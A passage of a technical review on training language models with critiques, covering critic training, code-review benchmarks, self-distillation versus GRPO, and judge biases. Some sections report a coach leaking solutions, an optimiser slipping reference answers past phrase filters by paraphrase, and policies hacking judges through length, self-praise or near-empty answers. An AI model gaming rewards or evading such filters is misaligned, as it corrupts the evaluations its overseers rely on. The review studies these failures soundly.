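SDPO's extra computation is one pass of each answer through the teacher. This is much faster than writing an answer, because the teacher can process all the tokens at once, but it adds proportionally more computation for small models with short answers. For a similar method that uses reference solutions, Robert and Qader cite 20.6 seconds per training step, compared with 11.2 for GRPO. Experiential Learning adds the same kind of pass and a written assessment of every answer, which came to 2,048 assessments per training step in Ye and colleagues' experiments. GRPO with a judge needs as many, so the two methods use about the same amount of computation in that comparison. GRPO with unit tests or a scalar reward model doesn't need written assessments.

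## How are critics trained and tested?

Every method that trains a policy on critiques depends on the critic, and even a fluent critique can be useless. For the faulty Python function, a critic might write "The code is clear, but it could handle boundary cases more carefully." This sounds sensible, but a programmer would learn almost nothing from it. A good critique has four properties, and a critic can have some of them without the others:

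| Property | Critique of the function that lacks it |
|---|---|
| It finds real errors | "The function is correct." |
| It doesn't invent errors | "Don't include n. The function also crashes when n is 0." |
| It locates the errors | "One of the returned numbers is wrong." |
| It leads to a better answer | "`n + 1` is wrong. Use `n + 2`." |

A critic's *recall* is the share of real errors that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its reported errors that are real.

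A critic can also judge answers accurately without helping to improve them. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the model's accuracy at judging answers rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model revised its answers using these critiques, it solved only 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% using critiques from before the fine-tuning and 14.4% without any critique. The critiques often contained vague suggestions or just restated the task.

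The model's answers were wrong about 86% of the time, so a critic that called every answer wrong would probably have scored above 80.6%. With a stronger base model that solved about half the problems, judging accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, but success after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

### OpenAI's early critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to imitate human critiques of summaries. They then asked people to find flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques to choose from. People with help found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw the writer had deliberately hidden, and people found these 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without, so the extra critiques were about as reliable.

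Saunders and colleagues found that the models were better at recognising that a summary had a flaw than at describing it. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear evidence that this gap narrowed with model size.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it as follows:

1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as they would in a code review.
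2. They rank several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug is helps them tell which critiques found it.
3. A scalar reward model learns to predict these rankings.
4. PPO trains the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, and in over 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique.

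CriticGPT's critiques also contained invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by searching for longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training a policy. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, the resulting critiques were more complete than those they wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own.

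CriticGPT was also useful beyond code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", and asked people to review the answers it flagged. In 24% of these cases, reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers this poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may be because CriticGPT selected weaker answers for review. The study didn't test whether a policy trained on the improved ratings would write better code.

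### Rewarding critics for better revisions

Human rankings are expensive, and they only indirectly measure whether a critique helps. If a program can check the revised answer, the critic can earn a reward for the result of its advice. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind called CTRL. The critic and the model that writes the code both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and only the critic's weights change. Training uses 18,820 programming problems:

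1. The code model writes a program, and unit tests check it.
2. The critic reads the program and the test results and writes a critique. Fine-tuning then teaches it to write such critiques without seeing the results.
3. Reinforcement learning follows. The critic samples a group of critiques of the same program, again without test results.
4. The code model revises the program once for each critique.
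5. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and updates the critic.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, one round of criticism and revision raised the success rate from 7.9% to 11.8%, and five rounds raised it to 16.2%. One round with the critic also raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved fewer problems with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

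Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning on CodeContests came from breaking fewer correct programs. After fine-tuning only, the critic's advice corrected 3.5% of all programs but broke 3.0%. After reinforcement learning, it corrected 4.7% and broke 0.9%. Only 7.9% of the programs were correct to begin with, so the fine-tuned critic's advice broke about 38% of the correct ones, and the final critic's advice broke about 11%.

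Rewarding a critic for revised answers can also make it recommend too few or too many changes. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several such rewards on school mathematics problems. When every correct revised answer earned 1, the critic discouraged changes, which protected right answers but left many wrong ones uncorrected. When correcting a wrong answer earned 1 and preserving a right one earned only 0.2, the critic recommended too many changes. In both cases, the critic improved at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, but got worse at judging the other. They therefore train the critic to judge correctness first, then add the reward for revised answers while continuing to reward correct judgements.

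Tang and colleagues used a similar combination for RefCritic:

reward = judgement + λ × share of revised answers that are correct

The judgement term is 1 if the critic is right about the original answer and 0 otherwise. The second term counts only when the critic correctly identifies a wrong answer. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning on judgements alone raised the success rate after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, and further training with both terms raised it to 21.2%. Teaching the critic to judge through reinforcement learning was therefore more useful than teaching it to imitate a larger model's critiques.

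For tasks without a definite answer, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) proposes another reward for the critic: the share of revised answers that are preferred to the original. This reward needs no ground truth, but it makes the critic's training depend on how reliable those preferences are.

### Learning to Coach

In Experiential Learning, an untrained coach gives the policy general advice. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, trained the coach itself. Their method has four steps:

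1. A model with fixed weights, the *actor*, attempts a maths problem or plays a game.
2. The coach reads the attempt and samples eight different sets of notes.
3. The actor tries again once with each set of notes.
4. A program gives each set 1 if the new attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO uses these rewards to update the coach.

The actor and coach start from the same Qwen3 model. In the games, FrozenLake and Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid but doesn't receive all the rules. The table shows success rates on the second attempt, except for the column without feedback. In the "own attempt" column, the actor rereads its first attempt and tries again.

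| Task and actor | No feedback (%) | Own attempt (%) | Untrained coach (%) | Trained coach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 1.7B | 7.4 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 65.4 |
| Sokoban, 4B | 3.8 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 23.6 |
| Maths, 1.7B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Maths, 4B | 67.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| Maths, 8B | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

Training the coach made a large difference in the games, where it learned to infer missing rules from the actor's moves. In maths, most of the gain came from having a coach at all. Training it added only 1.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

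Compared with an untrained coach, a coach trained only on maths raised accuracy on AIME 2026 by 1.5 points for the smallest actor and 1.8 for the largest. It also helped outside maths, raising success by 2.9 points on FrozenLake and 1.8 on Sokoban and improving instruction following on IFEval. These gains suggest that the coach learned a general skill, but a small one. On FrozenLake, the actor won 26.3% of games with this coach, but 36.5% when it reread its own attempt instead.

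Repeating the process with updated notes helped further. After ten attempts, the 4-billion-parameter actor had solved 82.6% of the maths problems, compared with 77.0% in a single attempt with twice the usual token limit. Chen, Ye and colleagues conclude that coaching uses computation more effectively. However, ten attempts can use five times as many actor tokens as the doubled limit allows, plus the tokens in the coach's notes. Two attempts, which are closer to the single longer attempt in computation, reached 78.7%.

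### Does the critic criticise or give away the solution?

A critic that is rewarded for the revised answer gets the same reward whether it explains an error or supplies the solution. For the Python function, "Don't include n" and a complete corrected program would both earn 1. Supplying the solution may be fine if the only goal is a correct answer, but it is more of a problem when the critiques are used to train a policy, because the policy may just copy the solution.

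In *Learning to Coach*, for example, a coach trained on FrozenLake wrote notes for one map that listed the exact position of every obstacle and the four moves to the goal, so the actor needed only to follow them. In maths, the coach has instructions to keep "candidate answers with confidence" in the notes. It doesn't see the correct answer, so it has to work out any answer it passes on. This means part of its benefit could come from solving the problem again.

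Chen, Ye and colleagues also tried rewarding notes for their effect on other problems, where the solution to the original problem is useless. In the games, these notes transferred much better. But one of their examples still presents a fixed route as a general strategy, and that route would lead into an obstacle on the map described above. The approach doesn't work for maths, because one problem's solution seldom helps with another. Notes from other problems lowered the smallest actor's accuracy from 64.4% to 51.3%, even with a trained coach.

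Other researchers try to detect leaks directly. Tang and colleagues used rules to filter their fine-tuning data, removing critiques that might reveal the solution. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a helper model to rewrite questions, and penalizes it if the rewritten question makes the correct answer much easier for a third model to predict. A good hint also makes the correct answer easier to predict, so the penalty needs a suitable threshold.

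Filters for particular phrases are easier to evade. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that its optimiser learned to pass on the reference answer when nothing restricted it. A filter for phrases such as "The final answer is 42" stopped the obvious cases but missed paraphrases. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. This removes critiques that did not contribute to the improvement, but a critique that leaks the solution could still pass both checks.

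### How well do recent critics do?

Many current benchmarks test critics on code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, in which a model reviews a program change without being told that it contains a bug. Three language models then decide whether any of the reviewer's top five comments describes a bug that developers later fixed. SecPRBench, from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses security flaws from systems such as Firefox and OpenSSL. CR-Bench, from *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), measures the share of known defects that a critic finds and the share of its comments that a developer could act on.

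Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, test whether a critic's review leads to a better program. They built their benchmark, c-CRAB, by turning human reviewers' comments into tests. A coding model revises the program using the critic's review, and the revision has to pass the test.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, open-source code | A known bug in the top five comments | 71.9% |
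| SecPRBench | A known security flaw in the review | 78.1% |
| CR-Bench | A known defect in the review | About 33% |
| c-CRAB | A revised program that passes the test | About 40%, for four tools together |

The benchmarks use different bugs and models, so these results don't form a ranking. CRBugBench gives the best view of progress, with the top score rising from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in five months of 2026. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change was accepted, but only 64.2% of those the reviewers had missed. Models did much worse on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Comments in the code also sometimes misled them. Even Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps.

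CRBugBench doesn't measure precision directly, although the limit of five comments discourages long lists of guesses. Precision is hard to measure because a comment that matches no known bug may still be correct. On the security benchmark, OpenAI's Codex Security tool lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

c-CRAB shows why finding an error isn't enough. In one case, a database field could hold only 200 characters. A human reviewer recommended a type without this limit, while Claude Code noticed the problem but suggested a limit of 400 characters or a note in the documentation. The revised program failed the test. However, the test looked for the exact type that the human had recommended, so it could also reject other good solutions.

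*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether critics can locate errors in 200 mathematical proofs by leading models. People labelled every step, and any step that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. The errors are the models' own, which makes the test more realistic than one with inserted errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests reviewers of scientific papers, found that every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions inserted by a language model.

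Checking a critique may be easier than writing one. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4. Agreement can be high without much skill if most critiques deserve the same verdict, so the figure doesn't show that a weak model can reliably supervise a strong one.

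### Which source of feedback helps most?

Xie and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on the same model's programs for CodeContests. All figures are percentages of all programs:

| Feedback | Correct after revision | Corrected | Spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The model's own critique | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Raw test results | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o's critique | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
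| The model's own critique, based on test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| The trained critic's critique, without test results | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The model's own critiques helped little because it often missed its mistakes or "corrected" programs that already worked. After five rounds, its average score on three programming benchmarks was slightly lower than without any criticism. Tayal and colleagues explain that self-correction fails when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, and that reflection cannot supply missing knowledge. Debate between several models has the same weakness if they share biases.

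Test results solve part of this problem by showing reliably whether a program works. They were most useful when the model first turned them into a critique. But *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports that critics sometimes defended their own wrong answer even after seeing the correct one, so the researchers made the critic restate the correct answer before explaining the mistake.

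A stronger critic can help when no tests are available, but the benefit depends on the model that receives the critique. In *Learning to Coach*, coaches with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters helped a 4-billion-parameter actor about equally, while larger actors did much better. *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (2026) gave three models structured critiques of their scientific plots. As scored by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash improved by 8.4 points, GPT-5.4-mini by 1.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.6. Gemini started with the lowest score, so it had the most room to improve.

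Human comments are most useful where people have information that the critic lacks, such as a project's priorities or what a user wanted. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found that human and AI reviewers often focus on different aspects of a program. But combining the two kinds of review doesn't always help. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

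## Do the reported advantages over scalar rewards hold up?

When a method that uses language feedback beats GRPO, the words may not be the reason. The critic may be a much stronger model than the policy, for example, or the GRPO run may have ended while accuracy was still rising. A fair comparison meets six conditions:

- Both methods can use the same facts, such as test results or a reference solution.
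- Both get the same help from other models.
- Both use about the same computation, including the critic's.
- Both train until they stop improving.
- The test problems are new to the policy.
- The evaluator is independent of the source of the feedback.

Robert and Qader also warn about small models and competition maths. On AIME, a single answer changes the score by more than three points, and two runs of the same model can differ by up to fifteen points. Even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo, so results from Qwen alone are weaker evidence. They also recommend a placebo test, in which the teacher gets irrelevant information or none.

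### The main comparisons with GRPO

RLTF trains a policy with critiques from a model about 30 times the policy's size, while single-turn GRPO uses only a reward. Multi-turn GRPO is a fairer baseline because it gets the same critiques. RLTF-SD still beat it by 45 percentage points on Knights and Knaves and by 2.5 on MATH500, so it makes better use of the critiques. But training the policy directly on the larger model's solutions might have helped as much, and Song and colleagues don't list that among their baselines.

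Other parts of their design are sound. The policy is a Llama model, and the scores come from the last checkpoint, which avoids picking one that scored well by chance. RLTF-SD's lead over multi-turn GRPO was much smaller on WritingBench, where GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, than on LitBench, which also supplied the training stories. On AIME 2024, RLTF-SD beat single-turn GRPO by 3.0 percentage points, less than one question is worth.

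Ye and colleagues kept more conditions equal when they compared Experiential Learning with GRPO. The weak point is that GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and graded the results, although they report that the main trends held with a stronger judge.

SDPO needs no stronger model, and unit tests evaluate its output independently. Its teacher gets more information than GRPO, which gets only a pass or a fail. The method is designed to use this extra information, so the comparison can still be useful if the gain comes from the feedback and carries over to new problems, but later tests cast doubt on both conditions.

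### Does the content of the feedback matter?

One test is to keep the training method but remove the content of the feedback. Song and colleagues told the policy only "correct" or "incorrect", and RLTF-SD did worse. But this removed the larger model's knowledge along with its words, so the experiment can't show which of them had helped. The same result could also occur if the critiques had given away the solution.

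A small experiment on SDPO had the opposite outcome. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, used KernelBench, a set of tasks that ask for fast programs for graphics processors. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, trained briefly on five of these tasks. In one version, the teacher read structured feedback on whether each program compiled, whether its output was correct and how fast it ran. In the other, it had no such feedback. The table shows the percentage of programs that were both correct and faster than the reference:

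| Run | With execution feedback | Without execution feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 28.8 |
| Average | 26.3 | 30.4 |

Feedback made the result slightly worse in every run, but the effect was much smaller than the variation between runs. Barnes suggests that measured speed already gives the model enough information, or that such a large model gains little from error messages. The setting was also unfavourable to training of any kind, since GRPO averaged 30.6% at its best checkpoint, while the model succeeded 39.8% of the time without the extra training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how feedback affects longer training that does improve the policy.

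### SDPO on unseen problems

SDPO appeared in January 2026. Its main coding experiment used the same problems for training and testing, and held back only some of the unit tests. In October, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter split in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026), training on half of the problems and testing on the other half. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps on three models, four times each.

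The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | SDPO: training problems, same tests | SDPO: training problems, new tests | SDPO: unseen problems | GRPO: unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's gains on its training problems mostly held up on new unit tests, so the policy had learned to solve those problems, not just to pass particular tests. SDPO brought no improvement on unseen problems, where Olmo ended at 21.0% with SDPO and 34.1% with GRPO.

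SDPO was already behind on unseen problems after 80 steps, about as long as in the original comparison, so longer training doesn't explain the gap. It trailed by 3.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.5 for Qwen3-14B and 7.5 for Olmo, though the Qwen3-14B gap was within the variation between runs. The training set was half of the original 131 problems, and having only about 65 may have encouraged memorisation. But GRPO trained on the same problems and still improved on new ones.

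SDPO did outperform GRPO on the problems and over the training length that Hübotter and colleagues chose. Adhinarta and colleagues also found SDPO ahead on training problems for all three models at 80 steps. But GRPO was still improving, and it overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after about 160 steps. By step 200, Qwen3-8B solved 46.2% of its training problems when trained with GRPO and 44.0% when trained with SDPO, as judged by new unit tests. With Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems.

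### Effects on other subjects

Hübotter and colleagues had also reported gains in science and tool use. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time, again for 200 steps, and tested it on all five:

| Training subject | Accuracy in that subject, SDPO (%) | Accuracy in that subject, GRPO (%) | Average change in the other four, SDPO | Average change in the other four, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
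| Biology | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO improved faster early on in biology, chemistry and physics, but by the end the two methods averaged almost the same in the training subject, at 66.1% and 67.0%. SDPO kept a clear lead in chemistry. In tool use, it finished below the original model's 57.9%.

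SDPO and GRPO differed more in their effect on the other subjects. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered accuracy elsewhere, while GRPO lowered it hardly at all. After SDPO training on physics, the model's accuracy at tool use fell from 57.9% to an average of 12.5%, though the four runs varied widely.

This conflicts with the SDPO paper, which reported that SDPO harmed earlier abilities less than GRPO did. Robert and Qader called the question unresolved in August. By then, another team had already found that SDPO causes more forgetting over a sequence of tasks. The new results add to the evidence against SDPO, but the disagreement may still depend on the choice of tasks and training length.

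### Does self-distillation push towards higher reward?

Self-distillation would work as well as reinforcement learning if its teacher were ideal. Adhinarta and colleagues define the ideal teacher as

π*(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β controls how far the teacher departs from the policy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the policy writes one correct version of a function 15% of the time, a different correct version 5% of the time, and faulty versions otherwise. With β = 1, the ideal teacher gives the two correct versions probabilities of about 30% and 10%. It favours correct answers without preferring either version, so their ratio stays at three to one.

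In self-distillation, the advantage of a whole answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the policy's. For an ideal teacher this equals R/β − log Z, where R is the reward and β is a constant. Log Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels out on average and leaves only R/β. Adhinarta and colleagues use this to prove that moving towards an ideal teacher changes the weights in the same direction as maximising the reward.

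A real teacher might point elsewhere. To check, they compared each method's first update with the direction that would raise the reward on unseen problems. For a small step of size η in direction g,

change in average reward ≈ η × (∇J · g)

where ∇J is the gradient of the reward on those problems. *Cosine similarity* measures the agreement between the two directions, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions:

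| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | −0.167 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +0.013 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 | +0.062 |

SDPO's updates hardly varied between runs, while GRPO's were noisy. Self-distillation does provide the steady signal its developers promised, but on these problems the signal is largely unrelated to whether the model can solve new ones.

Similarity was measured only at the start of training, and it doesn't reliably predict the final result. SDPO's similarity was slightly positive for Olmo, even though Olmo's accuracy on unseen problems fell the most. The accuracy results are therefore stronger evidence than the similarity measurement.

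### When the teacher doesn't need the solution

A related method, *On-Policy Self-Distillation* (OPSD), gives the teacher a reference solution to a maths problem. In the original experiments, the teacher also had the advantage of running in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, while the policy it trained answered directly.

Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two advantages separately. They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on three maths competitions with thinking turned off, where the original model scored 19.3%:

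| What the teacher read besides the problem | Teacher in thinking mode (%) | Teacher not in thinking mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| Nothing | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Thinking mode accounts for nearly all of the gain. Giving the teacher the correct solution worked no better than giving it an irrelevant one, and the best teacher was given no solution at all. Training taught the policy to reason at length even with thinking turned off. Its answers became several times longer, and many contained a stray end-of-thinking marker.

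Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern in a separate study at Meta. With a thinking teacher and a policy that answered directly, leaving out the solution raised the policy's final accuracy by 15.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The difference for the smallest model was too small to be clear.

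These tests show that a gain from self-distillation is poor evidence that the policy learned from the extra information, unless an otherwise identical run without that information does worse. The tests used reference solutions, not critiques, so they don't show that critiques are useless.

### Why a well-informed teacher can teach badly

One proposed cause is that the teacher already has the solution and doesn't need words like "wait" or "maybe", so training makes the policy less likely to write them. The policy doesn't have the solution, however, and may need to reconsider.

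Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five thinking models with OPSD on maths. All five got worse, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B dropped the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%. When the same model learned from the larger Qwen3-8B, which was not given a solution, its accuracy rose to 39.2%. When the larger teacher was also given the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%. Both runs used the same maximum answer length, so the solution itself seems to have lowered accuracy.

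The models lost most when they were allowed to write long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did about as well as before or better, but with 32,000 or more they gained less from the higher limit. Kaur and colleagues also counted *forks*, positions where no next token has a probability of 25% or more. Giving a thinking model the full solution reduced the typical share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. Giving it only the final answer did less damage. For models that answer directly, the solution hardly changed the share of forks, and OPSD slightly improved their accuracy.

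SDPO's shorter answers are therefore an ambiguous result. They save computation if the missing text was repetition, but they may hurt performance on harder problems if it was useful checking.

Another proposed cause is that self-distillation narrows the range of solutions. SDPO's teacher is often given a successful answer from the policy's own group, usually the kind that the policy already writes most. Unlike the ideal teacher, SDPO's teacher then favours that version over other correct ones. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Adhinarta and colleagues likewise found that SDPO led to fewer structurally different programs per training problem than GRPO did.

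Finally, a teacher may know the solution without noticing where the policy went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal tested three abilities separately. On problems that the models had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, giving them the solution raised success from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. It also helped them recover when they had to continue from a faulty piece of reasoning. But they could apparently solve the problem again without diagnosing the mistake, because even with the solution, they identified only 13% to 26% of the faulty pieces when asked whether the reasoning so far was correct.

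Maniparambil and colleagues similarly found that a teacher given the reference solution provides little signal at the policy's errors. Even averaged over a whole answer, that signal didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same problem.

### Critique-conditioned self-distillation

Maniparambil and colleagues' remedy, also from October 2026, is to write the critique first and only then rescore the answer:

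1. A critic reads the problem, a wrong answer and the reference solution.
2. It quotes each faulty sentence and explains what is wrong.
3. The teacher reads this critique and rescores the answer.
4. Training makes the wrong tokens less likely, but only in the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it. The usual GRPO update covers the whole answer.

The teacher was worse at locating errors without the quotation. Without the explanation, it lowered the probability of the wrong tokens much less, and a larger teacher raised that probability.

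The critique also made the teacher more likely to prefer words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" or "but". Maniparambil and colleagues examined the tokens that the critique affected most on logic puzzles. Among these, the teacher preferred such a word 23.9% of the time after an error, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. When the teacher was given the reference solution instead, the figure was 4.9% in both places.

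For a training test, they used 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles with four to eight characters. After 100 steps, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct solved puzzles with nine to eleven characters:

| Training method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9 |
| GRPO with critiques by GPT-5-mini | 56.4 |
| GRPO with a teacher that reads the solution | 56.7 |
| GRPO with both | 60.6 |
| GRPO with both, but the model writes its own critiques | 59.3 |

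This comparison meets several of the conditions for a fair test. The puzzles were larger than those in training, a program could check the answers, and the critic had the same solution as the teacher in the third row. The model's own critiques worked nearly as well as GPT-5-mini's, and writing them added only 6% to the time per step.

Critiques alone, however, were no better than the solution. The benefit came from combining the two, and it amounted to about 12 of the 300 test puzzles. Every version also used GRPO's reward, so the experiment doesn't show that critique-conditioned self-distillation works by itself. Critiques did beat reference solutions in Kara and Ersoy's experiment.

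In these runs, the critic commented only on wrong answers from groups that also contained a correct one. A smaller trial covered groups in which every answer failed. It used four puzzles with 16 characters that Olmo-3-7B-Think had never solved in 64 attempts. GRPO solved one by chance, and training with critiques solved two of the other three. Each method had only one run. Every critique in the paper used a reference solution, which real users can rarely provide.

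### Methods outside these tests

The criticism applies mainly to methods that train a policy to match a teacher that has extra information. Adhinarta and colleagues tested two such methods, on tasks with checkable answers and models of up to 14 billion parameters. They deliberately left out methods that keep GRPO's reward and use the teacher only to adjust the weight of each token.

Generative reward models, rubrics and Text2Grad use words to calculate rewards, so they don't depend on a teacher of this kind. The feedback-conditional policy, critique fine-tuning and RLTF-FM don't either, since they train on the comments directly. RLTF-SD, Critique-GRPO and GOLF use a better-informed version of the policy, but that version writes a new answer and a reward shows whether it succeeded. These methods have had few independent tests, and Critique-GRPO's lead over GRPO disappeared in Huang and colleagues'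 test.

Experiential Learning most resembles the methods that did badly, because it uses the same kind of loss and no reward. Its teacher receives general advice, which reveals less of the answer than a solution does, and Ye and colleagues tested it on new prompts. Nobody has yet given its teacher advice meant for a different prompt, as Adhinarta and colleagues did with solutions.

These results don't apply when SDPO trains a policy on a single hard problem just to solve that problem, because it doesn't matter then whether the policy improves at anything else.

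## How do judges' biases lead to reward hacking?

Many of the results so far depend on a judge that either supplied the reward or graded the trained model. A judge's random mistakes do limited harm in training because they partly cancel out over thousands of answers. A *judge bias* is a systematic preference for features unrelated to quality, so its effects build up instead. If a judge favours long answers, repeated updates push the policy towards writing longer ones.

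### Which biases do judges have?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, distinguish bias from ordinary error. A judge that overlooks a wrong sum makes an error, while a biased judge changes its verdict when only an irrelevant feature changes. To measure 12 biases, they took pairs of answers from NVIDIA's preference collection. For biases about style, a language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained a feature, such as extra length or a confident tone, and the better answer lost it. The table shows the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after such changes:

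| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 10.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar, 8B) | 12.5 | 22.2 | 11.4 |

The scalar model's total covers only nine biases because it scores one answer at a time, and the other three involve comparing answers. On the same nine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average reversal rate is about 8.5%. Some of these reversals are ordinary inconsistency. The changes made 384 of Claude's correct verdicts wrong but also made 291 wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

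A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its robustness. Two scalar reward models each judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but the changes to those pairs reversed 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compares judges' choices with people's. When people called two answers equally good but the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. Judges also favoured the first answer on every criterion. A policy can easily exploit the length bias by writing longer answers. It can't control the order in which answers are shown, so position bias mostly adds noise if that order is random.

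*Self-preference* is a judge's bias towards its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

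Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, and the bias persisted with or without a rubric. Differences in answer quality cannot explain this, because the ranks being compared are for the same answer. However, a model may favour its own answer because it repeats the same mistakes when judging, rather than because it prefers the style. Either cause would be a problem when a policy judges its own answers.

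Training experiments have also produced policies that win judges' approval through *self-praise*, by saying that their own answers are good. Lyu, Zhao and Qin report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) that some judges accept nearly empty answers as correct.

### How training amplifies a bias

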